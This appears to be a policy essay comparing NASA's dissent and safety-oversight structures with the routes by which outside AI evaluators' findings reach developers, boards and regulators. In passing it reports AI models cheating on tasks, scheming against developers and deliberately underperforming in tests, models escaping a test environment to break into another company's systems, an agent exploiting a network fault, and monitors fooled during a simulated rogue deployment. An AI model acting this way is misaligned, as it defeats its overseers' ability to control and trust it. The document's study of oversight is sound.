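Both sides agreed that foam from the ramps might seriously damage the shuttle, and that the crew could probably survive if it did. The astronauts would inspect the shuttle in orbit and could wait at the International Space Station for a rescue if it was too badly damaged to land. O'Connor and Scolese said publicly that they did not consider the foam a threat to the crew's safe return, and they did not press their objections further.

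The remaining question was how much risk to take with the vehicle and the programme's future, which is more a question for an Administrator than for an engineer. Griffin argued that waiting for new ramps would crowd the remaining flights into the last years before the Shuttle retired in 2010, creating the kind of schedule pressure that had contributed to earlier accidents.

Discovery launched on July 4 and returned safely. That doesn't prove Griffin right, because a launch with a one-in-fifty chance of disaster would also usually succeed. Before Columbia, shuttle managers had made the similar mistake of treating a series of harmless foam strikes as evidence that foam wasn't dangerous.

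The dissent did not delay the flight, and NASA was already planning the redesign that it later carried out, but the dissent ensured that Griffin accepted the risk knowingly and in public. In 2003 O'Connor had deferred to the shuttle managers over a few photographs, but in 2006 he opposed a launch that the Administrator wanted. NASA's new rules and the memory of seven deaths probably both contributed to this change. NASA had not yet written down the current procedure for dissent, so the case is better evidence for giving senior technical officials a say than for the procedure.

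### Starliner: a cautious decision after a bad argument

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station on its first crewed test flight. Helium leaked from its propulsion system, and five of its 28 small manoeuvring thrusters failed as it approached the station. Most of them later worked again, but engineers could not fully explain the failures.

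Boeing argued that the capsule could bring the crew home safely, but in August NASA decided to send it back empty. All the leaders in the final poll, including those from engineering and safety, supported the decision. Starliner landed without trouble in September, and Wilmore and Williams returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

This reversed the reasoning the Columbia board had criticised. Boeing could not show convincingly enough that the thrusters would work, so NASA did not wait for its own engineers to show that they would fail. The choice was also easier than in 2003, because NASA had another spacecraft available and did not have to improvise a rescue. Starliner's uneventful landing does not show that NASA was too cautious, for the same reason that Discovery's did not prove Griffin right.

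The unanimous poll gave outsiders a misleading impression of how well the system had worked. In February 2026 NASA published an investigation that found failures of leadership and culture as well as hardware. During the flight, arguments about how to bring the crew home had descended into unprofessional behaviour. The new Administrator, Jared Isaacman, criticised managers for letting their wish to keep Starliner as an alternative to SpaceX influence technical decisions. He also classified the flight as NASA's most serious type of mishap, about 20 months after the thrusters failed.

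Technical authority therefore seems to have helped NASA reach a safe decision about the return, but it did not prevent the earlier decisions that put two astronauts aboard a capsule with poorly understood thrusters. An evaluator of AI systems could likewise persuade people at a final launch meeting after having little influence on the months of design choices before it.

### Artemis II: disagreement about a heat shield

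NASA's Orion capsule flew around the Moon without a crew in 2022, on the Artemis I mission. Its heat shield is supposed to char and wear away gradually during re-entry, but pieces of charred material broke off. NASA's inspector general reported in May 2024 that this had happened in more than 100 places.

NASA announced its explanation that December. Gas had built up inside the shield's outer material, which was not porous enough to let it escape, and the pressure had cracked the char. The shield for the next mission, Artemis II, was already attached to the capsule. NASA decided to keep it and change the capsule's path through the atmosphere so that less gas would build up. An independent team reviewed the analysis, and agency leaders backed the decision.

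Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-protection engineer who had left NASA, was the most prominent critic. He argued that the agency did not understand the problem well enough to rely on its models. Isaacman invited him and other outside experts to discuss the evidence in January 2026, then expressed full confidence in the heat shield, but Camarda remained unconvinced. Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026 and brought them home safely.

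NASA had better evidence about the shield than it had about foam in 2003, since it had recovered the damaged shield, tested the material and asked outsiders to check its conclusions. But Camarda objected that the models might be wrong in a way that everyone using them had missed. Formal dissent is a poor way to expose such an error, because the officials who hear an appeal are likely to rely on the same analysis. As a former employee, Camarda was also outside the formal dissent procedure, and he got a hearing because Isaacman chose to give him one.

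### Where the chains meet

The most obvious weakness in NASA's system is that the Administrator heads both chains. An engineer can appeal past a project manager who is worried about a deadline, but the final appeal goes to someone who also has deadlines, set by the President and Congress. This is hard to avoid inside one organisation because somebody has to decide, though in the STS-121 case it was clear who had made the decision.

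The chains can also meet much lower down, at a centre director who supervises both the engineers who object and the projects they object to. For large programmes that involve several centres, NASA's rules from about 2007 passed technical authority directly from headquarters to the engineering department, so that no director would have to judge a dispute between their own centre and another. This arrangement did not cover disputes within a single centre.

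Someone must also be willing to start an appeal. Members of the team that assessed Columbia's damage told investigators that they had feared ridicule from colleagues and managers. NASA now forbids retaliation, and its technical authorities are supposed to look for people who disagree and help them make their case. The ban does not cover everything that can happen to someone who annoys a boss, such as being given a dull next assignment.

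Hyde and two colleagues provide some evidence that employees use the procedure. In a seminar at Goddard, each presented an example of a formal dissent, including one about a space telescope's thrusters and another about a laser. They also complained of "churn", in which people keep arguing about a decision or threaten a formal dissent without filing one. In their experience, the most common form of churn was a disagreement that dragged on because nobody had filed. People may have been afraid to file, or filing may take more effort than complaining.

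In July 2025, more than 280 current and former NASA employees sent a collective formal dissent to the interim Administrator, Sean Duffy, about cuts and other changes. Flying reported that they warned of a climate of fear that silenced employees. Stand Up for Science's *The NASA Voyager Declaration* explains that the signatories wrote to Duffy because he was the final step in the chain of technical authority. Formal dissent works best when the person at the top is free to agree with it, but the White House was behind many of the changes, and Duffy served the President.

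Outsiders can't easily tell how often that happens. The 2020 memo requires centres to keep lists of dissents but not to publish them. Ames reports its annual total to its own director. NASA marked the decisions from its 2018 review for internal use only, but a website that collects freedom-of-information releases has posted them. POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a study of dissent procedures across the US government, found few public cases in which dissent had led to a change. Successful dissents may attract less attention, since an engineer who persuades a manager to replace a valve rarely makes the news. NASA could help settle the matter by publishing how many dissents it receives, how many reach headquarters and how many change a decision.

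### The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel

After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, Congress established the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a small group of outside experts who review NASA's safety work. Like NASA's technical authorities, the panel cannot stop a flight on its own.

At first the panel was not very independent of NASA either. Under its November 2003 charter, reprinted in the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *First Quarterly Report* (2005), the Administrator appointed all of its members, up to nine, for two-year terms, and up to four could be NASA employees. The panel reported to the Administrator, and NASA's safety office provided its staff and its annual budget of about $555,000.

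At the end of 2005 Congress required the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to report every year to Congress as well as to the Administrator. For as long as the Shuttle flew, the panel also had to assess whether NASA was following the Columbia board's recommendations. Congress thus received an account of safety at NASA from people outside both chains of command. This channel is less direct than that of the Pentagon's test director, whose report on a particular weapon must reach Congress before full production. The panel usually comments on patterns, such as schedule pressure or unclear responsibility for risk, and does not hear appeals from individual engineers.

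A panel that visits once a year can miss problems that employees see every day. In 1996 the panel reviewed NASA's plan to hand much of the Shuttle's operation to a single contractor and concluded that the effort had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, the team NASA had asked to examine the Shuttle warned that the desire to cut costs was eroding the programme's ability to manage risk.

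The panel can, however, keep raising a problem after managers have turned to other things. In 2009 it warned that NASA's approach to designing spacecraft would work only if everyone agreed on what "sufficiently safe" meant. More than a decade later, NASA quoted the warning in its governance handbook and acknowledged that it still needed to define how safe is safe enough.

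## AI evaluators who report to the developer, since 2023

An outsider who tests an AI model has usually depended on the developer at every stage, whereas an engineer at NASA can appeal past a project manager. Before autumn 2026, the developer typically invited the evaluator, decided how long and how deeply it could test, and received the findings. The developer then reviewed what the evaluator wanted to publish and decided whether to release the model.

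This arrangement grew out of informal trials. METR's first listed evaluation, from March 2023, covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR called its early tests informal pilots. It wanted formal arrangements and commitments on access but did not yet have them.

METR now lists 15 evaluation reports on particular models, 12 of them produced in partnership with a developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Alibaba Qwen models, which anyone can download. METR can also test a commercial model without the developer's help once it is on sale, but by then the developer has already decided to launch.

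Evaluators differ in how much they rely on developers for money. METR takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, though it makes heavy use of free access to the companies' models. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and never makes payment depend on the results, but an assessor may still hope for another contract.

### Testing o3 in a hurry

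METR published its results for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on April 16, 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. METR wrote that it had tested o3 for a relatively short time and only with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. It expected more effort would have produced better performance. It found o3 trying to cheat in 1–2% of attempts, and warned that testing a model's abilities before release is not enough to manage the risks.

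A short test can find a fault, as the UK AI Security Institute showed when it broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. A short test that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose that half of all models have a certain serious fault, and that an evaluator has a 10% chance of finding it on each day of testing. After five days without a finding, there is still a 37% chance that the model has the fault. After 15 days the chance is 17%, and after 30 days it is 4%.

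In all three cases the developer could truthfully announce that outside experts had found no serious fault, after itself choosing how many days they had to look. A financial auditor who had too little time would have to tell the client's audit committee. METR had no such committee to tell, so it put the warning in its public report.

### What evaluators may publish

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. Assessors can publish research only after OpenAI has checked it for confidential information and factual errors and approved it in writing. Confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs and anything assessors discover by using them. The terms of the contract are also confidential.

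An assessor under these terms that finds a dangerous weakness a week before launch can tell OpenAI, but it can't warn anyone else without permission unless a law or a court requires it to. It still needs approval to publish after the launch. One of the excerpts lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model will probably be obsolete.

OpenAI cites Apollo Research's report on o1, an earlier reasoning model, as an example of research it reviewed and approved for publication. Apollo had found that o1 could scheme against its developers in tests. This is good evidence that OpenAI does not block every criticism, but outsiders can't work out how many reports it blocked.

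The contracts also let OpenAI decide how much an assessor sees. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave some testers versions without safety measures and let several organisations read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. An assessor who can read this reasoning is more likely to notice when a model is deliberately underperforming. OpenAI provides such access when it considers it necessary, and an assessor who disagrees has nobody else to ask for it.

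### Better terms for the Frontier Risk Report

METR negotiated more freedom for its first Frontier Risk Report, which it published in May 2026. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised it on the project's structure and the agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. These companies let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored the models.

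METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of METR's announcement.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its finding that AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which are the equivalent of a model's chain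 of thought.

METR had less freedom about five weeks later, when it needed OpenAI's approval for the text of its GPT-5.6 Sol assessment. METR probably had more bargaining power in the joint project, because a company that rejected terms the other three had accepted would have stood out.

A company that controls the evidence can still weaken a report. If METR concluded that a company's monitoring was poor but couldn't disclose why, readers would have to trust METR, and the company could dismiss the conclusion as unsupported. METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than tests at each public launch, and it is probably right about risks from internal use. But its report was not tied to any decision, so none of the four companies had to wait for it before going ahead. The Pentagon, by contrast, has to wait for its test director's report.

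METR (2026) published both its original and updated reviews of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, with an appendix on the differences. In that part of the report, Anthropic argued that automated research posed little catastrophic risk. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied five passages that it had redacted from the public version, a draft of its own internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public risk report too. Publishing both reviews is an easy safeguard for any evaluator whose client sees a draft, since readers can judge whether the second version is better informed or just gentler.

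### From a finding to a release decision

At OpenAI, an evaluator's finding goes to staff and may then reach the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions.

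Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, the company "may" ask outside experts to help the group assess a proposed launch. It also commits to documenting why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, drawing on the experts' recommendations "as available and appropriate". An outside finding can therefore change a launch, as the UK institute's jailbreak did, but OpenAI can launch without asking for one.

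OpenAI sometimes answers its assessors in detail. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, it asked outsiders to review its method for estimating how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. If it did this for every assessment, it would have something close to a duty to respond, though without a deadline.

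Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Staff compiled a report on the model's abilities and collected comments from inside and outside the company. Before going ahead, the two had to send their decision, the report and any outside feedback to the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2026 Anthropic moved much of this analysis into periodic risk reports that cover several models at once.

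Google DeepMind's 2025 framework relied on internal councils. When a model reached a critical level of ability, staff had to write a safety case, a structured argument that the risks were acceptable. The company could make the model generally available only after the appropriate governance body judged the safety case adequate.

| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | What the board or trust sees |
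|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, with outside experts if the company wants them | Company leadership | The Safety and Security Committee oversees decisions |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Testing staff, plus internal and outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The decision, the report and outside feedback, before the company proceeds |
| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | Staff who test the model and write the safety case | An internal governance body | The framework promises no report to the board |

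Anthropic's 2025 rule most resembles the Pentagon's, because the evidence had to reach a second audience before the company acted. But the company's own executives compiled that evidence, so the rule did not guarantee an unfiltered report.

These routes are hard to follow from outside. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn mainly from older high-risk industries. They found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for risk governance was 20%, but a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 75%. Each of the missing practices already appears in at least one competitor's framework, so the gap is not mainly a scientific problem. The scores measure written commitments, so a company might behave better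 or worse than its framework suggests.

Even when evaluators have a clear escalation route, the developer still decides whether to launch. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public because of its hacking abilities, while OpenAI released the similarly capable GPT-5.5 with safeguards. Transformer pointed out that nothing would have stopped Anthropic from doing the same.

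### OpenAI's reviews of November 2026

OpenAI tightened its internal reviews after some of its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It was also disputing a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and maintained that the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

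OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and feedback. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the new requirements on November 18.

OpenAI's safety measures divide a model's life into research, internal use, and release to customers. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

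The review before internal use is an improvement, because a model in internal use can reach the internet, OpenAI's source code and its staff's messages. But OpenAI describes outside testing of its most capable models as part of the last stage, before public release. An outside evaluator who starts then can't influence the earlier decision to give the model access to the company's own systems.

An incident in September shows why the person who receives a warning also needs the authority to act. A research agent exploited a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff stopped the work two and a half hours after that. OpenAI has since built a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But most of the delay came between review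 and action, so the control will help only if someone on duty is willing and allowed to use it.

### The board that dismissed its chief executive

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board controlled the company through its nonprofit parent, and its first duty was to the nonprofit's mission. On paper, this made it unusually well placed to hear a safety warning and act on it.

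Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. An investigation by an outside law firm concluded in 2024 that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety and that Altman's conduct did not require it. The two accounts are partly compatible, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive's reports without knowing of any particular danger. A board that distrusts its only source of information also can't easily find out whether a danger exists.

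The dismissal lasted five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. They gave the public almost no evidence, so employees and investors had little reason to side with them. If the dispute had been about an outside evaluator's written finding, that finding might have helped the directors. It would at least have given them a source of information other than Altman, whom they were supposed to supervise.

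### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and at first included Altman. That September it made the committee independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations of major models, and it can delay a release.

The committee gained a firmer legal basis in October 2025, when OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the change, and OpenAI accepted conditions to prevent that. Under OpenAI's memorandum with California, the committee is part of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The committee can require new safeguards or halt a release, even one allowed under the company's own risk thresholds.

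This is a real veto, which makes the committee about the best recipient an advisory evaluator could have. The weak point is the information it gets, since a finding may have to pass through the staff who manage outside testing, then the Safety Advisory Group, then the company's leaders. In the earlier worked example, a warning that had to pass through three such layers arrived intact only about half the time.

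Most of the people who might use the veto also have divided loyalties. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the restructuring. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano. Directors who know the business can understand what a delay would involve, but they also have a duty to help the company succeed. To address this, the memorandum requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether a director had done so.

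Christiano joined the Foundation's board on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. Critics suspected a public relations move during the uproar over the Hugging Face breach. Even if they were right, the appointment may still be useful. Christiano founded the research centre from which METR emerged and later led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, so unlike most directors, he can judge an evaluator's evidence without relying on the company to explain it.

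The memorandum also requires the Foundation to give the committee enough staff and resources. In November 2025, the Not For Private Gain coalition doubted that a handful of part-time directors could do the job. That month, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it settles problems quietly or never intervenes.

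### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave a similar role to people outside its board. Under the plan it announced in September 2023, five trustees with no financial stake in the company hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the directors, and over time a majority. Christiano was one of the first trustees but left in 2024 to work for the US government.

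The trustees can't halt a release. They would have to persuade the directors or replace them, which would be much too slow if a launch were a week away. But long before any dispute, they can choose directors who will take an evaluator seriously. Their best-documented decisions are appointments, beginning with Jay Kreps, a technology executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

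The trustees are more independent of the business than most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors because they don't run the company they oversee, but they also get less practice supervising it. Under the 2025 policy, they received outside feedback on a model only in the package Anthropic's executives sent them, and evaluators had no right to contact them directly.

A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic included this safeguard in case the experiment failed, which is sensible for an untested design. But the trustees would be most likely to face such a vote after they had made a decision that cost shareholders money, such as replacing directors who wanted to launch a profitable model.

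### An internal auditor for the board

Directors could learn more if some of the company's own staff reported to them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting the internal audit function that banks and listed companies have. Internal auditors check whether the company's controls work and report directly to the board. The board approves their plan of work, so managers can't quietly steer them away from an awkward subject.

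Gomez and colleagues distinguished audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's decisions. For GPT-5.5, a model audit would have retested the safeguards. A system audit would have checked whether OpenAI's monitoring could catch a customer using the institute's jailbreak. A governance audit would have examined who decided to launch without a successful retest and what they knew when they did.

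Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly. Governance changes more slowly, and auditing it takes fewer rare specialists. A company could therefore start with governance audits at modest cost and leave most model testing to METR and similar organisations.

The proposal favours a permanent chief auditor inside the company, with outside specialists for particular jobs. The chief auditor could see the most sensitive material, and the company could give each specialist only what the job required. For AI evaluators, the main benefit would be a second route to the board. An evaluator whose finding had stalled with the launch team could take it to the auditor, who could bring it to the board without the chief executive's permission.

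Internal auditors work for the company they audit, so their independence depends on whether the board, rather than the chief executive, controls their pay and dismissal. Their audits may also come too late. Gomez and colleagues cited an estimate that developers made a major release about every 110 days, which means an annual audit would come after roughly two out of three launches. They suggested rapid reviews and continuous checks for the areas that change fastest, though these would more often interrupt the safety staff whose work the auditors check.

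Few developers had committed to anything like this when Stelling and colleagues compared 12 companies' frameworks. Seven of the companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

### The case for private advice

Developers have good reasons to keep outside evaluators in an advisory role. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry's association, the Frontier Model Forum, argued that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it. A developer's own staff know the model better. Few outside organisations can test models rigorously and securely, and they lack common technical standards, so two competent evaluators might reach different conclusions. A developer that had to obey both could be unable to launch because the evaluators disagreed about method.

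The Forum also wants developers to choose when and how deeply outsiders test, because some tests are informative only at certain points. This reasoning is convincing for a test's design but much less so for its length. A developer that is behind schedule has reason to prefer a short test even when a longer one would reveal more.

Confidentiality has a stronger justification. An evaluator who published a working jailbreak before the developer fixed it would give attackers instructions. Developers also share more when they know trade secrets will stay private, and their reviewers can correct an evaluator's mistakes before publication. Security researchers accept similar limits and often give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish. Their practice supports a delay with a known end, but OpenAI's contract excerpts set no deadline for approving a paper.

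None of these arguments justifies keeping a finding from the developer's own board. Directors already have access to trade secrets, and an evaluator who writes to them isn't stopping a launch. The best objection is that a committee of part-time directors could receive more technical reports than it can read, most of them about faults that engineers will fix within days. The developer could avoid this by sending the directors only serious findings that remain unresolved shortly before launch, as long as the evaluator, not the launch team, decided which findings qualified.

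## Laws and proposals that give AI findings other recipients

A developer that chooses its own evaluators can usually choose who reads their findings. Lawmakers have begun to change this by requiring developers to send some safety information to officials. The European Union and California already have such rules, and New York and Illinois will start applying theirs in January 2027. Under nearly all of these rules, the developer sends the information, so officials may see only the developer's version of an evaluator's finding or may not see the finding at all.

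### What reaches the EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Companies can meet these duties by signing and following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission's AI Office supervises these companies.

Signatories must get qualified independent evaluators to test such a model, in addition to testing it themselves. The Code allows two exceptions. A signatory can skip outside testing for a particular risk if its model is at least as safe in that respect as one that has already been fully assessed. It can also skip outside testing if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when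 it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it launches the model in the EU. The report must explain why the signatory considers the risks acceptable. It must also include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow, or explain why there were none. A signatory acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version first.

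The Pentagon also has to wait for a report before it makes a production decision, but the tester writes that report. Under the Code, the developer writes the main document, and evaluators have no channel of their own to the AI Office. An evaluator could try to persuade the Commission's scientific panel, whose members can formally alert the AI Office to a risk, but a confidentiality agreement might prevent the evaluator from showing them the evidence.

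An evaluator's report could nevertheless have serious consequences if it reached the AI Office intact. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also appoint independent experts to examine a model directly.

How much the evaluator finds depends on its access to the model, which the Code requires to be "appropriate". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels of access to make this word more precise. At the lowest level, evaluators can only question the model and read its answers, and they learn little about how the company built it. At the middle level, they also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities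 it assigns to possible next words. At the highest level, they can examine all its internals and retrain it.

The researchers matched these levels to the Code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, but the AI Office doesn't have to accept their matches. They also found that testing time ranged from less than a week to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Unless the AI Office insists on more, a company could meet the requirement for outside testing with a hurried test that finds nothing.

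### Incident reports in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with further duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Covered developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries cover the stage that most worries Apollo Research, but the developer writes them,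 and the law gives the office no right to the evaluations behind them.

The office can pass incident reports to the governor, the Legislature and the federal government. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Neither can use SB 53 to stop a release.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the final version as closer to California's law than earlier versions were, but with a much shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. These reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write its own rules. The law firm Davis Polk explains that this office and the state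 attorney general will each enforce parts of the law. Penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

The 72-hour deadline is useful only if the new office has someone who can understand the report when it arrives, and the office is still small. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November it opened registration for large developers, and the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

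The public won't see the reports, which are exempt from New York's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposes sharing them confidentially with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. This could be particularly useful to states with few AI specialists.

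These laws are poorly suited to what evaluators usually find. Most of the incidents that developers must report involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The UK institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 hurt nobody, so OpenAI would not have had to report it. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count as an incident, but not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. This exclusion sensibly keeps an incident register from filling up with test results, but it also leaves out the warnings that evaluators produce before anyone gets hurt.

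An evaluator could try to report an incident itself. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York's office must accept reports from the public as well as from developers. However, OpenAI's confidentiality terms exempt only disclosures that a law or court requires, and New York's law permits the public to report but does not require it. An evaluator that reported an incident would therefore risk breaking its contract, although a court might refuse to enforce the contract against someone who warned the state of a serious danger.

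### The first compulsory audits

Early versions of the RAISE Act would have required outside audits, but the final version left them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. The act requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028.

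Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has followed its published safety framework and the law's other transparency rules. The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents it published with redactions. It can make the auditor read sensitive files on its premises and forbid note-taking. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the results, and neither can have a financial interest in the other.

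The auditor gives its report to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The developer makes the redactions and can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow.

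State officials have no explicit right to the full audit report, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out. Yet the law exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected that officials might obtain one. A simple amendment could give officials that right without exposing any secrets to the public.

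If OpenAI's framework had promised to retest every broken safeguard before a launch, an auditor could report that OpenAI broke this promise with GPT-5.5, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the attorney general can enforce the law. Without such a promise, the auditor might have no violation to report. NASA's technical authorities face the same limit when a project changes a requirement it set for itself. A developer that weakens its framework must at least publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

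Illinois also accepts incident reports from the public. Officials must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, so an evaluator who sent a warning would have no right to an answer. From 2029, the emergency management agency must give the legislature an annual report of anonymous, combined incident data. Lawmakers will be able to see from it whether companies use the channel. GAO had to do a special study to find that out about auditors' reports to the SEC.

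| Rule | What the developer sends | Recipient | Deadline | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Model Report, with available outside evaluations | AI Office | By launch, or up to 15 business days later | Ask for a recall, or fine the company |
| SB 53 | Incident reports | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Pass them on, or seek penalties |
| RAISE Act | Incident reports | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Write new rules, or seek penalties |
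| Illinois law | Redacted annual audit report | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 30 days after the company receives it | Seek penalties |

### California's voluntary audits

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither requires a developer to hire an auditor.

An early, more ambitious version of SB 813, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model then hurt someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The presumption would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Legislators later dropped it and proposed a state commission to set safety standards.

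In August they removed the commission too. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed the change but still considered the bill premature. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organisations". These organisations must report every year to the agency and the Legislature on their methods and on changes in their funding or governance that affect their independence, but they don't have to report what they found in any model.

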